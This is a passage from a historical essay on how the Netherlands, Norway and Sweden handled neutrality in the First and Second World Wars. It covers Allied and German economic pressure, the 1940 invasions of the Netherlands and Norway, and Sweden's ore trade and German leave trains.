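Balancing the two sides became much harder in 1917. In February Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare and threatened to sink any ship in the waters around Britain, but the NOT's agreement required Dutch ships to call at British ports in both directions, so most shipowners kept their ships in port. In April the United States, the most powerful neutral and the source of much of the Netherlands' food and fertiliser, entered the war.

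The Allies wanted the Dutch to cut food exports to Germany and to stop the Germans sending sand and gravel through the Netherlands to Belgium. Germany used the sand and gravel for roads, but also for concrete bunkers at the front. Meanwhile, the United States would release Dutch merchant ships in its ports only if they carried American goods to Britain and France. Germany objected, rightly in Abbenhuis's view, that a country which refused to let military goods cross its land could not let its merchant fleet carry them at sea.

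In March 1918 Britain and the United States seized 137 Dutch ships, about a third of the merchant fleet. They relied on the law of angary, an old rule that allows a state at war to requisition neutral property within its reach. Queen Wilhelmina called the seizure theft, but her government only protested. Germany demanded compensation for this leniency and threatened to declare war unless the Dutch gave it unlimited transit for war materials, and even for troops.

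The Dutch cabinet felt it could not accept Germany's demands. But the Allies did not want the Netherlands in the war so late, and let it give in to some of the German pressure. Germany settled for sand, gravel and ordinary rail freight, without troops or munitions. Neither side could spare an army to occupy the country that spring. The Dutch had given way to both sides within weeks, and stayed out of the war because both still preferred them neutral.

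The Dutch were humiliated again in April, when they announced an armed convoy to the East Indies and Britain refused to allow it. In November, with the war over, the new foreign minister let 70,000 German soldiers cross Dutch territory on their way home from Belgium. The Dutch disarmed them but did not intern them, although the Hague rules required it. The British foreign secretary dismissed the matter as a "technical error".

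Kruizinga and colleagues give figures for what the war did to shipping and to the economy:

| Year | Ships entering Dutch ports | National product (1913 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 16,996 | 100 |
| 1914 | 12,454 | 99 |
| 1915 | 6,851 | 94 |
| 1916 | 5,114 | 93 |
| 1917 | 2,184 | 84 |
| 1918 | 1,779 | 81 |

The tonnage of ships arriving in 1918 was about 9 per cent of the 1913 level. Abbenhuis puts it at 5.5 per cent, apparently from a different count. In 1917 people in Amsterdam rioted when the government exported potatoes in exchange for coal, and by September 1918 it was rationing fifty-five kinds of food and raw material. But the war probably killed only hundreds of Dutch people, most of them fishermen and sailors whose boats hit mines or met submarines. National product was back at its 1913 level by 1920.

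### What had changed by 1939

Neutrality had worked, and the Dutch kept it after the war, though they joined the League of Nations in 1920. They were more wary of commitments than Belgium. According to a British official broadcast of May 1940, reproduced in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, they had consistently refused outside guarantees and non-aggression pacts. In February 1937 their foreign minister refused an offer from Hitler. The Dutch position was that the inviolability of their territory was not open to bargaining.

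On 26 August 1939 the German envoy handed Queen Wilhelmina a declaration that Germany would respect Dutch neutrality, and Hitler repeated the promise on 6 October. The next day the commander of the German army ordered one of his army groups to prepare to invade Dutch and Belgian territory, according to the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment, reproduced on the history site PHDN.

The main new factor was the bomber. In August 1938 a German assessment described the Low Countries as an "extraordinary advantage" in an air war against Britain and France, as prosecutors later told the tribunal. German aircraft flying from their own short North Sea coast had to take long, roundabout routes to the ports and industry of southern England. From Dutch airfields the flight would be much shorter, so they could carry more bombs and less fuel. Bases there would also help Britain and France. The Ruhr, the centre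 of German heavy industry, was close to the Dutch border, and Hitler estimated that enemy bombers based in the Low Countries would need to fly barely a sixth as far as German ones to reach important targets.

On 23 May 1939 Hitler met his senior commanders in Berlin. His adjutant's minutes, which a prosecutor read out in court, appear in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1945), Harvard's edition of the trial record. Hitler had already decided to attack Poland and was considering what to do if Britain intervened. He called for seizing Dutch and Belgian air bases and told his officers to ignore declarations of neutrality. If Britain came in, he said, "we must occupy Holland with lightning speed" and win a new defence line as far as the Zuider Zee, the large inlet in the middle of the country. He expected Britain and France to support Dutch and Belgian neutrality at first,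 then press the two countries to cooperate, and he thought both would yield "under protest".

Hitler (1939), *Memorandum and Directives for Conduct of the War in the West*, a secret paper of 9 October, sets out the reasoning more fully. Like Moltke, Hitler saw the benefit of a covered flank, and he described the neutral Low Countries as "protective zones in front of the Ruhr". But he thought the protection would not last. Dutch and Belgian trade and colonies depended on British and French goodwill, so he believed the Allies could make both governments invite them in at any time, without breaking any law. Allied guns and aircraft would then be close enough to cripple the Ruhr. He concluded that waiting would not favour Germany.

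On 23 November he spoke to his commanders again, more bluntly. He called the Ruhr Germany's "Achilles heel" and said that mines sown along the English coast would force Britain to submit, but only once Germany held Belgium and the Netherlands. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), he dismissed breaking their neutrality as "meaningless", because nobody would question it after a German victory. He said Germany would do it less "idiotically" than in 1914, and that if Germany did not act, Britain and France would.

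It is uncertain how far Hitler believed this last claim. On 22 August he had told the same circle that Britain and France would not violate the neutrality of these countries. He had some reason to fear Allied pressure, given how the Allies had treated Dutch shipping in 1918, but the Dutch had also yielded to Germany then and had let no army in. PHDN also includes the tribunal's finding that British and French staffs had planned operations in the Low Countries only to defend them against a German attack. Even without this fear, Hitler had a reason to want the airfields and the coast, because he could use them for attacks.

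The old economic argument for sparing the Dutch had also weakened. The first war had shown that Britain could cut off German imports through the Netherlands whenever it chose. Hitler told his commanders in November that Germany could feed itself, and Germany had had a trade agreement with the Soviet Union since August.

### From a strip of the east to the whole country

Hitler announced his decision to attack in the west on 27 September 1939, the day Warsaw fell. According to a history of the campaign on ibiblio, an online library, his leading generals opposed it because they preferred to wait for the Allies to attack. The plans for the Netherlands changed several times. For part of the autumn, the army wanted to do little more than cross Limburg on the way to Belgium, the route Moltke had given up. The air force objected because that would leave the rest of the country open to the British.

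The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Directive No. 8, for the conduct of the war* (1939), dated 20 November, changed earlier orders so that German forces would move against the Netherlands at the start of the general offensive. They would advance only as far as a line along the river Maas and the Grebbe, a position east of Utrecht, which would have left the main cities unoccupied. The high command could not foresee how the Dutch would react, and hoped for a "friendly occupation" wherever they did not resist. So 25 years of armed neutrality had not convinced German planners that the Dutch would fight.

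Early in 1940 the German plan expanded to occupying the whole country, with airborne troops seizing its core on the first day. Planners had good reason to go beyond the November line, because Britain could have used the airfields and ports in an unoccupied western half. In February Alfred Jodl, the high command's operations chief, noted in his diary an idea of attacking the Netherlands for its value in the air war while guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality. The idea was never carried out, but it would have reversed the choice of 1914, when Germany invaded Belgium and spared the Netherlands. PHDN (1946) reproduces the trial session at which prosecutors used the diary.

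The attack on the Netherlands also helped draw the Allies north, away from the Ardennes, and the French sent their Seventh Army towards the Dutch town of Breda.

### Five days in May 1940

The Dutch had mobilised again in August 1939, and by May 1940 they had about 280,000 men under arms, but no tank force and few modern aircraft. They had asked Belgium to extend its defences north to meet theirs, but Belgium had refused. The commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman, therefore decided to hold the southern province of Brabant only lightly and to fight on the Grebbe line and behind the floods. As in Belgium, neutrality had ruled out a joint plan with the Allies.

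Bad weather and transport problems had delayed the offensive from November. The Dutch attaché in Berlin whose early warning had reached Belgium kept sending warnings, but the repeated postponements made his superiors doubt him. He warned them again on the evening of 9 May. The attack began before dawn the next day, and German envoys delivered a memorandum some hours later, as a prosecutor told the tribunal (PHDN, 1945). The memorandum accused the Dutch and the Belgians of agreeing to let the British and French march through to the Ruhr.

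Germany tried to end the campaign on the first morning by landing troops at three airfields around The Hague to capture the queen, the government and the high command. The attempt failed, and Dutch troops retook all three airfields by the evening. Germany lost well over two hundred transport planes in the campaign. The landings farther south were more successful. Paratroopers took the long bridges at Moerdijk and Dordrecht, which led over the great rivers into the fortified west, and other troops landed in Rotterdam and held a bridge there. At Gennep, on the Maas, Germans disguised as Dutch military policemen captured a railway bridge, and an armoured train crossed it and broke through the line in Brabant.

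The floods and forts protected against an attack from the east, but the paratroopers had opened a way in from the south. The French reached Breda on 11 May but were too few and too lightly equipped to retake the Moerdijk bridges. A German tank division crossed them and was in southern Rotterdam by 13 May. The same day, the Grebbe line gave way after three days of fighting, and the queen and her ministers left for Britain.

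On 14 May the German commander at Rotterdam threatened to destroy the city unless it surrendered. Talks were still going on when the bombers arrived. The Germans on the ground fired flares to call them off, and one formation turned back, but more than fifty aircraft dropped their bombs. The bombs killed about 850 people, and the fires left some 80,000 homeless. Under Directive No. 8, the air force was supposed to bomb open towns only for urgent military reasons.

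When the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht too, Winkelman ordered his troops to lay down their arms that evening, and he signed the surrender the next morning. Zeeland, where French troops were fighting alongside the Dutch, held out a few days longer. About 2,200 Dutch soldiers had died. During the occupation, which lasted until May 1945, the Germans and their helpers murdered about 102,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews, and some 20,000 people died in the famine of the last winter.

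## Norway: tied to Britain in the first war, invaded in the second

Norway stayed out of the First World War, but it helped Britain so much that the historian Olav Riste called it "the neutral ally". Germany tolerated this without invading. Early in the Second World War, Norway was trading more evenly with the two sides than it had by 1918, but Germany invaded it on 9 April 1940, a month before attacking the Netherlands.

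In 1914 Norway had been independent for only nine years and had fewer than 2.5 million people. Its foreign policy consisted of neutrality and trade. Haug's encyclopedia article *Norway* (2016) describes a belief among Norwegians that Britain would protect them in a European war. Unlike Belgium, Norway had no guarantee of its neutrality. The main powers had promised in 1907 to respect its independence and territory, but Tenold, a historian of Norwegian shipping, notes that Norway failed to get its neutrality secured in the same treaty.

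Norway could not feed itself, and it depended on British coal and on imports that the British navy could stop. Its merchant fleet was the fourth largest in the world, with about a ton of shipping for every inhabitant, but the steamers needed British coal too. Norway also could not answer British demands, as the Dutch could, by pointing to a German army on its border. The Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told parliament that Norway was the weakest of the three Scandinavian countries because Germany was not threatening to invade it and it was unlikely to join Germany. Britain could therefore press Norway hard without much risk.

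### Fish, copper and coal

In October 1914 Britain told Norway to stop re-exporting contraband to Germany. The Norwegian government, like the Dutch, left the matter to private bodies. Associations of importers and producers in each trade, such as the cotton mills, made agreements with the British authorities, and Britain let their supplies through.

Norway could still sell its own products, and by 1916 its exports to Germany were worth more than four times as much as in 1913. Fish and minerals mattered most. In 1915 Germans bought so much fish, often from boats still at sea, that Norwegians had trouble getting any. Fish brought in about a quarter of Norway's export earnings, but by one estimate Britain supplied 85 per cent of the coal, salt, petroleum and other goods that the fishing industry needed.

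Britain first tried to outbid the Germans. From February 1916 it bought fish through secret agents, which drove prices up further, and it spent £11 million on fish it did not want. In August the two governments agreed that Britain would buy, at fixed prices, the fish Norwegians did not eat, though Norway kept the right to send 15 per cent of its fish exports to Germany.

The dispute over copper was more bitter. Norway sold Germany pyrites, an ore that contained copper, and imported refined copper for its own use. Around Christmas 1915 Britain gained control of American copper exports, which let it threaten Norway's imports. In April 1916 the British envoy, Mansfeldt Findlay, wrote to Ihlen that Norwegian copper was almost certainly going into shells that killed British soldiers, and probably into submarines that sank Norwegian ships. He called the copper's inflated price "the price of blood".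 Ihlen replied that neutrals had the right to trade with both sides, which was correct under the Hague rules. Norway nevertheless signed an agreement on 30 August to stop exporting copper pyrites to Germany.

Germany retaliated in the last week of September, when its submarines sank ten Norwegian ships in the Arctic, on the route to Russia. Norway then banned belligerent submarines from its waters and warned that it might attack them without notice. The quarrel lasted until late January 1917, when the two countries signed a trade agreement and Norway changed the wording of the ban.

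Britain had worried that Norway might give in to Germany, and accused Norway of breaking the agreements on fish and pyrites. Around the new year, during a cold winter, Britain stopped exporting coal to Norway. In mid-February Norway agreed to end all pyrites exports to Germany. Germany had just resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, so Norwegians had less reason to worry about offending it.

Riste regards the two agreements of August 1916 as the turning point in Norway's relations with the belligerents, while Haug suggests that they may have been just two of many small steps towards Britain. Riste's view has some merit, since the earlier arrangements mainly covered goods that Britain could stop at sea, whereas the August agreements directly involved the Norwegian government and gave Britain control over what Norway did with its own products.

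### The Tonnage Agreement and the losses at sea

Britain also wanted Norway's ships. Early in 1917 it asked several neutral countries to sell it merchant vessels. Norway instead proposed an exchange, which became the Tonnage Agreement that spring. Armed British ships would carry coal across the dangerous North Sea to Norway. The Norwegian ships they replaced, which could not carry guns because they were neutral, would work for the Allies elsewhere. In return, Britain guaranteed Norway's coal supply.

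The Norwegian Shipowners' Association signed the agreement, an arrangement that disguised the government's part in it. Haug writes that the agreement gave Britain "full control" of the merchant fleet, but the terms Tenold quotes were a little narrower, covering only ships that Norway did not need for its own trade, and only "so far as possible". Even so, in January 1918 Norwegian ships made up almost 80 per cent of the Dutch and Scandinavian tonnage serving the Allies in the war zone, although Norway owned little more than a third of those countries' combined fleet.

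Norway lost shipping equal to about half the tonnage of its 1914 fleet, according to Tenold. Koren (2021), in *The coal trade surplus and merchant seafarers in British-Norwegian relations*, counts more than 800 Norwegian ships sunk by hostile action and about 2,100 seafarers dead. Haug gives 889 ships and about 2,000 sailors, while Tenold gives almost 950 ships and more than 2,100 seafarers. The ship counts probably differ because some include vessels that disappeared. Nearly half of Haug's 889 ships sank in 1917, but losses fell by more than half between March and July, after Britain began escorting ships in convoys.

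Norwegian owners kept sending ships out partly because it was profitable. A compulsory, state-backed insurance scheme spread the cost of each sinking across all owners. When a submarine sank the steamer *Nydal* in May 1917, the insurance payment left its company with a book profit of 1.4 million kroner. The crew survived, but sailors who lost their ship generally received only half a month's extra pay and some compensation for their belongings. At home, shipping shares rose almost sixfold during the war while wages lagged behind prices, and in June 1917 more than 300,000 people demonstrated against the cost of living.

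### Why Germany tolerated the neutral ally

Germany was still getting some supplies from Norway and could already punish it with submarines. An invasion would have brought the British navy into Norwegian ports, the outcome Germany most wanted to avoid.

In early 1917 the German naval staff drew up a plan for war in case Norway joined Germany's enemies and gave Britain bases on its coast. The plan involved laying mines, occasional advances by the fleet and perhaps airship raids on southern towns. The army had no part in it. Haug concludes that Norway was in most danger when it asked for British support or Britain offered it, although Norwegian politicians thought that support protected them. So Norway could favour Britain a great deal in trade, provided it kept British forces off its territory. It came close to that limit in the autumn of 1918, when it gave in to Allied pressure and mined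 its own waters to complete a barrier against German submarines.

### Raeder's case for bases

When war came again, Norway and its neighbours declared their neutrality. On 2 September 1939 Germany promised to respect Norwegian territory, but warned that it would not let any other power violate Norway's neutrality. The promise was probably sincere at first. Ziemke, in *The German Decision To Invade Norway and Denmark*, a US Army history, notes that as long as Norway stayed neutral, German ships could travel safely through the Leads, the sheltered channel between the Norwegian coast and its outlying islands. In winter, German ships used this route to carry Swedish iron ore from the port of Narvik.

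The idea of invading Norway came from the German navy. Many of its officers believed their fleet had achieved little in 1914–1918 because Britain had shut it inside the North Sea. Admiral Wolfgang Wegener argued in a 1929 book that bases in Norway would have forced the British blockade line back towards Iceland. So the navy now valued Norway as a route to the Atlantic, a use the planners of 1917 had not considered.

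On 3 October 1939 the head of the navy, Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, ordered his staff to find out which Norwegian ports would make good bases and how Germany could get them. He thought joint German and Soviet pressure might be enough. The staff chose Trondheim and Narvik but doubted that taking them was wise, since the supply lines would be long and German ships would lose the protection of neutral waters. The army's chief of staff was also unenthusiastic. Raeder put the case to Hitler anyway on 10 October. Hitler was busy planning the attack on France and the Low Countries and said he would consider it.

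### Quisling and the *Altmark*

Raeder returned to the subject on 8 December, and three days later he met Vidkun Quisling, a former Norwegian minister of war who led a small party modelled on the Nazis. Quisling told him that the Norwegian government had secretly agreed to let Britain occupy the country, and offered his party's help in occupying it first. Raeder warned Hitler that Quisling might only be serving his own interests, but recommended him. After meeting Quisling on 14 December, Hitler ordered the high command to study how to take Norway. Four days later he told Quisling that he would still rather keep Norway neutral.

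Quisling got money for his party but took no further part in the military planning, because the Germans suspected he had exaggerated his influence. Ziemke thinks Hitler's sudden interest was due more to the Soviet attack on Finland of 30 November, since Allied troops on their way to help the Finns might occupy Norwegian ports. The German leadership was still divided. In January the naval staff argued that no British landing was imminent and that a German one would be dangerous, and Raeder agreed that it was best to leave things as they were.

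The *Altmark* incident made the planning urgent. On 14 February 1940 the *Altmark*, a German tanker, entered Norwegian waters on its way home with about 300 captured British seamen aboard. The Norwegian naval command suspected that it was carrying prisoners but let it pass. Two days later British destroyers chased it into a fjord, where men from HMS *Cossack* boarded it and freed the prisoners after a short fight. The crews of two Norwegian torpedo boats protested but did not fire.

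Norway had a good legal case against Britain under the naval convention of 1907, although the *Altmark*'s long voyage down the coast stretched the idea of "mere passage". The incident hurt Norway politically with both sides. The British government complained that Norway could not stop Germany misusing its waters, and Hitler concluded that Britain would no longer respect Norwegian neutrality. He ordered faster planning on 19 February, and two days later he offered the command to General Nikolaus von Falkenhorst.

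### The directive of 1 March

Hitler's *Directive for "Fall Weseruebung"* (1940), the order to prepare the occupation of Norway and Denmark, gives three aims. The operation was to prevent "British encroachment on Scandinavia and the Baltic", to guarantee Germany's ore supply from Sweden, and to give the navy and air force "a wider start line against Britain". The first two aims were at least partly defensive, but the third was a reason to attack even if Britain had no plans for Norway.

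Hitler wanted to use as few troops as possible and make up for their small number with daring and surprise. He wanted the operation to look like a peaceful occupation for "the military protection of the neutrality of the Scandinavian States". If the Norwegians or Danes resisted, his forces were to crush them by all military means.

Two days later, expecting the Allies to land soon, Hitler demanded that his forces be ready to reach northern Norway by about 17 March. Finland made peace on the night of 12 March. German naval intelligence intercepted a message ordering British submarines to disperse, and the high command concluded that the Allies had given up for the time being. Hitler hesitated while he looked for a justification. On 26 March Raeder told him that an Allied landing was no longer an acute danger, but that Germany would have to occupy Norway sooner or later. He advised doing it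 soon, because the nights after 15 April would be too short to hide the fleet and the preparations had stopped all other naval operations. On 2 April Hitler set the invasion for 9 April.

### What Britain and France were planning

Within a month of the start of the war, Winston Churchill, who headed the navy ministry, asked the British cabinet for permission to mine the Leads and stop the ore ships, according to Derry's *Norway and the War*, a chapter of the British official history. The cabinet put him off. In January 1940 Britain asked Norway and Sweden to let its navy operate in Norwegian waters, and they refused.

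The war in Finland led to a larger plan, which the Allied leaders approved on 5 February, the day the German planning staff first met. Troops would land at Narvik, officially on their way to help the Finns, and occupy the Swedish ore district. Other forces would take Trondheim and Bergen, and raid Stavanger to destroy its airfield. Britain expected to eventually commit about 100,000 men, and France 50,000.

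The plan depended on Norwegian and Swedish consent, and both governments refused to let the troops cross. On 12 March the Allies decided to try a landing anyway, to "test on the Norwegian beaches the firmness of the opposition". The troops were to go ahead only if they could avoid serious fighting. Finland made peace that night, which removed the Allies' excuse for landing, and Britain stood most of the force down.

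A new French government revived the idea later in March, this time in two parts. The navy would mine the Leads in Operation Wilfred. The Allies assumed the mining would provoke Germany, and under Plan R4 their troops would sail for Narvik, Trondheim, Bergen and Stavanger as soon as Germans landed in Norway "or showed they intended to do so". The planners expected the Norwegians to welcome the troops, or at worst to resist briefly, and gave little thought to a strong German attack. Wilfred was due on 5 April, but a dispute with France over a separate plan to mine the Rhine delayed it by three days.

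British destroyers laid the mines near Narvik at 4:30 a.m. on 8 April. German warships had begun leaving port late on 6 April and were already heading up the Norwegian coast. When the British navy learned that the German fleet was out, it hoped for a battle at sea and put the troops bound for Bergen and Stavanger back ashore so that their cruisers could join the search. *9th April*, another chapter of Derry's history, judges that this threw away the best chance of recovering the position on land. The fleet fought only brief clashes with the Germans at sea.

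### Whether Germany acted to forestall the Allies

Germany said that it had come to protect Norway from a British invasion, and its leaders repeated the argument at their trial in Nuremberg. According to a United Nations review of the law on aggression, the judges held that a state may act first on foreign territory only in case of "an instant and overwhelming necessity for self-defence". They found that Germany had planned the attack, at most, to prevent an Allied occupation at some later date, not to forestall an imminent landing. They also noted that nobody had offered any excuse for invading Denmark.

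The tribunal was right about April 1940, but two of its claims are too strong. It said that Germany had made its plans "long in advance of the Allied plans", yet Churchill proposed mining the Leads at about the time Raeder first asked about bases, and both sides planned their landings over the same winter. It also said that Germany was not acting to prevent an imminent Allied landing, but this does not describe early March well, when Hitler expected the Allies within weeks and they did intend to come. If he had invaded on 17 March, the argument that he was forestalling them would be much stronger, though the third aim of his directive would still weaken it.

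By April, even Raeder no longer thought the danger was acute. Ziemke finds no evidence that Hitler knew about Wilfred or Plan R4, and thinks it very unlikely that he would have sent his small fleet to Norway if he had expected the British navy to be there at the same time. General Walter Warlimont, a German staff officer, later argued that Germany had no need to hurry. He thought the German offensive in France would have forced the Allies out of any Norwegian ports they had taken, and that Germany could then have occupied Norway more easily.

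The German fear had some basis, though. *9 April revised*, an essay by Lars Borgersrud, says that Magne Skodvin, the leading Norwegian historian of the occupation, taught that Britain had hardly any invasion plans after the peace in Finland. That is hard to reconcile with Plan R4. British troops were aboard their ships on 7 April, and although their orders depended on a German move, the mines were meant to help provoke one.

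Each side prepared to enter Norway partly because it feared that the other would get there first. Both valued the coast, and neither trusted Norway to keep the other out. Every step by one side, such as the boarding of the *Altmark*, gave the other a reason to hurry. In 1917 the same fear had kept Germany out, because an attack would have given Britain the bases. But in 1940 Germany thought it could seize all the main ports in one morning, before the British navy could respond. The Allies underestimated the risk of a German landing because they believed that Trondheim and Narvik were beyond Germany's reach.

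### The state of Norway's defences

Norway had neglected its forces after 1918, partly because neutrality had worked and partly because many Norwegians assumed the British navy would always protect their coast. The governing Labour Party also distrusted the officer corps. Conscripts trained for only a few months, the air defences included six fighters, and the navy still used a ship built in 1858. The government had begun to spend more in the late 1930s, but from a very low level.

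On paper, Norway's army could raise 90,000 men, but in April 1940 it had about 16,000 under arms, many of them in the far north guarding against the Soviet Union. The first German landing force to arrive by sea was smaller, at 8,850 men. But Norway's six divisions had to mobilise separately, in towns far apart, and the Germans landed in those towns. German planners calculated that taking seven ports would deprive Norway of half its regiments, nearly all its artillery and almost every airfield before the army could assemble.

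The government also had some warning. Around midday on 8 April a Polish submarine sank a German transport off the south coast. Norwegian fishermen rescued about a hundred soldiers, who said they were on their way to "protect" Bergen. Even so, the Germans took the Norwegians by surprise everywhere except Oslo.

### Two months of fighting

At Oslo, guns and torpedoes from old coastal forts sank the new German cruiser *Blücher* in the fjord below the city, and the delay gave the government time to escape inland. Denmark had given up at once, but Norway chose to fight. Within a week, Allied troops landed at Narvik and at Namsos and Åndalsnes, two small ports in central Norway. German aircraft made it very hard for the British navy to support the troops, and by the first week of May the Allies had left both smaller ports.

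Narvik was almost out of range of the German air force. The British navy destroyed all ten destroyers that had carried the German troops there, and Hitler nearly ordered the survivors to cross into Sweden and accept internment. The Allies withdrew in early June only because France was collapsing. The Norwegian army surrendered on 9 June, two months after the invasion. It had held out far longer than the Dutch or the Belgians.

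Ziemke gives these losses:

| Country | Losses |
|---|---|
| Germany | 1,317 killed, 1,604 wounded, 2,375 lost at sea or missing |
| Britain | 1,869 in the land fighting, more than 2,500 at sea |
| Norway | 1,335 |
| France and Poland | 530 |

The German navy suffered most in proportion to its size. At the end of June it had only one heavy cruiser, two light cruisers and four destroyers fit for action, which gave some comfort to the British, who were expecting an invasion. In return, Germany secured its ore route and gained the bases Raeder had wanted. *The Campaign in Retrospect*, the closing chapter of Derry's history, describes those bases as a serious threat to British control of the northern approaches to the Atlantic. Ziemke thinks they brought no decisive improvement, because Britain could still block Germany's access to the open sea and the ships lost in taking the bases offset much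 of the gain.

Norway remained under occupation until May 1945. The Germans and their Norwegian helpers deported more than 700 Jews, nearly all of whom died.

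## Sweden: neutral through both wars by trade and concessions

Sweden had not fought a war since 1814, and neither side invaded it in either world war. In the first, its government leaned towards Germany and quarrelled with Britain until Swedes went hungry. In the second, it sold Germany iron ore and ball bearings and let German soldiers use its railways, then moved towards the Allies as Germany weakened.

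### From Hammarskjöld to the 1918 agreement

Many Swedes in 1914 feared Russia, which ruled neighbouring Finland, and looked to Germany for protection. The queen was a German princess, and much of the officer corps admired the German army. The court still had political weight. In February 1914 King Gustaf V criticised his government's defence policy in front of 30,000 farmers who had marched to the palace. According to 1914-1918-online's *Domestic Politics and Neutrality (Sweden)*, the Liberal cabinet resigned soon afterwards, although 50,000 workers had marched in its support. Hjalmar Hammarskjöld, a conservative lawyer, became prime minister.

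According to 1914-1918-online, when war broke out, Swedish leaders had reason to fear a German ultimatum to join the Central Powers, because of remarks Kaiser Wilhelm II had made to the king in 1913. The ultimatum never came. Germany was content with a friendly neutral that kept selling it ore.

Britain was less content. Hammarskjöld, an expert in international law, insisted on Sweden's full right to trade with both sides. The Dutch and the Norwegians let private bodies promise Britain that imports would not go on to Germany, but Sweden passed a law in 1916 that restricted such promises. Sweden could be stubborn for a time because it could hold up the British supplies for Russia that crossed its territory. Early in 1917 Hammarskjöld turned down a draft trade agreement with Britain. Bread was already rationed. His support collapsed, and he resigned in March with the nickname "Hungerskjöld".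 Crowds demonstrated against food shortages that spring.

A Liberal and Social Democratic government took office in October 1917 and reached an agreement with the Allies in May 1918. Sweden would lend them about 400,000 tons of shipping and limit its ore exports to Germany, and in return the Allies would let grain and other goods into Sweden. Swedish industry had meanwhile done well. Golson and Lennard's *Swedish business in the First World War* describes how Swedish firms sold heavy industrial goods and metals to both sides, and how the ball-bearing maker SKF came out of the war as an international company.

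Hansson, the Social Democrat who led Sweden through the Second World War, did not intend to repeat Hammarskjöld's policy. In 1938 he said his party was not prepared for "absolute neutrality" and promised only to keep the country out of war.

### The Winter War and the Allied request for passage

The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939. Sweden had declared itself neutral in the war between Germany and the Allies, but it did not declare neutrality in this one and called itself a non-belligerent. Franssen's *How neutral was Sweden really in World War Two?* mentions food and medical supplies as the aid this status allowed. Sweden also sent about 135,000 rifles, some 300 artillery pieces and 50 million cartridges. More than 8,000 Swedes volunteered, and a volunteer air unit flew a dozen Swedish fighters over northern Finland.

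The government would not send regular troops, although many army officers wanted to fight. *Justifiable caution* (Gilmour, 2025), a defence of Swedish policy, attributes some of Hansson's firmness to his visit to the Western Front in July 1918. He was a reporter then, and the ruined towns shocked him.

On 2 March 1940 Britain and France formally asked Sweden and Norway to let a force cross their territory to help Finland. This was a pretext for occupying the Swedish ore district, as the Swedes suspected. The Allies also planned a second operation, in which four to six divisions would land in Norway and move into southern Sweden to help the Swedes against the expected German counter-attack. Allied planners hoped this would draw in about twenty German divisions.

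Sweden refused the next day. Passage would have broken the Hague rules, but the practical objection was stronger. Germany had made clear that it would respond to an Allied landing, so Sweden would have become the battlefield the Allies were looking for. The Swedish government, which had been carrying messages between Helsinki and Moscow, urged the Finns to accept Soviet terms, and they did so on 12 March.

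Swedish suspicions of the Allies were well founded. In May, after the German invasion of Norway, the most senior official in the British Foreign Office wrote that "the best thing that could happen would be a Swedish-German war".

### Iron ore

Before the war, iron ore made up about half of Sweden's exports to Germany. Fritz, in *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II*, gives the amounts by the weight of iron in the ore, from which the shares follow:

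| Year | Iron in Swedish ore (million tons) | Share of German supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 6.2 | 41.2% |
| 1940 | 5.3 | 39.9% |
| 1941 | 5.0 | 26.9% |
| 1942 | 4.2 | 23.2% |
| 1943 | 5.6 | 27.5% |
| 1944 | 2.6 | 23.9% |

The Swedish share fell after 1940 mainly because Germany had captured the mines of Lorraine and Luxembourg. Swedish ore was still hard to replace. Its high iron content saved German industry about 2 million tons of coal a year, as well as labour and furnace capacity. Sweden was also the only source of certain low-phosphorus grades used in armaments steel.

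Swedish ore was also cheap. *The Economics of Neutrality* (Golson 2011), a doctoral thesis on Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, cites a German industry study from the mid-1930s. A ton of pig iron cost about 42 marks to make from Swedish ore, before tax, and 97 marks from German ore. Sweden hardly raised its price during the war. In August 1941 the ore cost Germany 1 per cent less than in 1938, while Sweden was paying more than twice the 1938 price for German coal and coke.

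Sweden had little choice but to buy coal from Germany. It mined almost none itself, and Britain and Poland had supplied 70 per cent of its imports. After April 1940 Germany blockaded the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, so all of Sweden's imported coal had to come from Germany or German-held Poland.

Golson and Fritz differ on how eagerly Sweden delivered the ore. Golson sees restraint, because Sweden could have raised its exports to German-controlled Europe by 73 per cent after losing its British customers, but did not. Fritz writes of a Swedish "joy of delivery", since ore paid for coal. These accounts are compatible if Sweden wanted to sell only enough to keep the coal coming. Sweden had also promised Britain orally in December 1939 that it would limit its ore exports to Germany.

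A German invasion would have put the supply at risk. The northern mines, at Kiruna and Gällivare, lay beyond the Arctic Circle and depended on a single electric railway and a distant power station, which Swedish troops could have wrecked before the Germans arrived. German officers knew this, and early in 1940 German military intelligence proposed sabotaging the mines, the railway and the power supply if the Allies landed in Norway. Gilmour reports that Hitler stopped the scheme to keep his own plans for Norway secret, and preferred to ask Sweden to guard the sites better.

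Germany was also getting the ore without having to keep an occupying army in Sweden, which probably protected Sweden more than any fear of sabotage did. Nickels (2025), in *Lessons from Small-State Deterrence*, notes that Hitler thought occupied parts of Russia could supply ore if Sweden did not, and concludes that Sweden was better at appeasing the belligerents than at deterring them.

### Leave trains, 1940 to 1943

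Germany first demanded the use of Swedish railways in April 1940, to supply its troops at Narvik. Hitler told a Swedish representative that he had crushed two countries and would do the same to any other that opposed him. The Swedish government refused to carry troops or munitions while Norwegians were still fighting, but it allowed through a train with food, clothing, medical supplies and medical staff. On its return journey, the train took home more than 500 stranded German sailors.

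This position became hard to hold in June. Norway's army surrendered, which removed the reason Sweden had given for refusing, and France was collapsing, so nobody could help Sweden. The cabinet gave way on 18 June, and Sweden and Germany signed an agreement on 8 July. At first a daily train could take 500 German soldiers in each direction between southern Norway and the Swedish port of Trelleborg, and a weekly train served the Narvik area. Most of the soldiers were going on leave or returning from it, and they travelled without their weapons. Sweden wanted equal numbers to travel each way so that Germany could not use the trains to build up its garrison.

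The quotas soon rose. By August 1943 the trains had carried slightly more than a million passengers each way, counting soldiers once per trip. Germany could also send munitions and other war material. The men on the trains were safe from the British submarines and aircraft that threatened troopships.

The Hague land convention plainly forbade all this, because Germany was still at war with Britain and with the Norwegian government in exile. Hansson admitted the breach in his diary, writing, "So now we have broken our precious and strict neutrality," but added that it would have been unreasonable to risk war.

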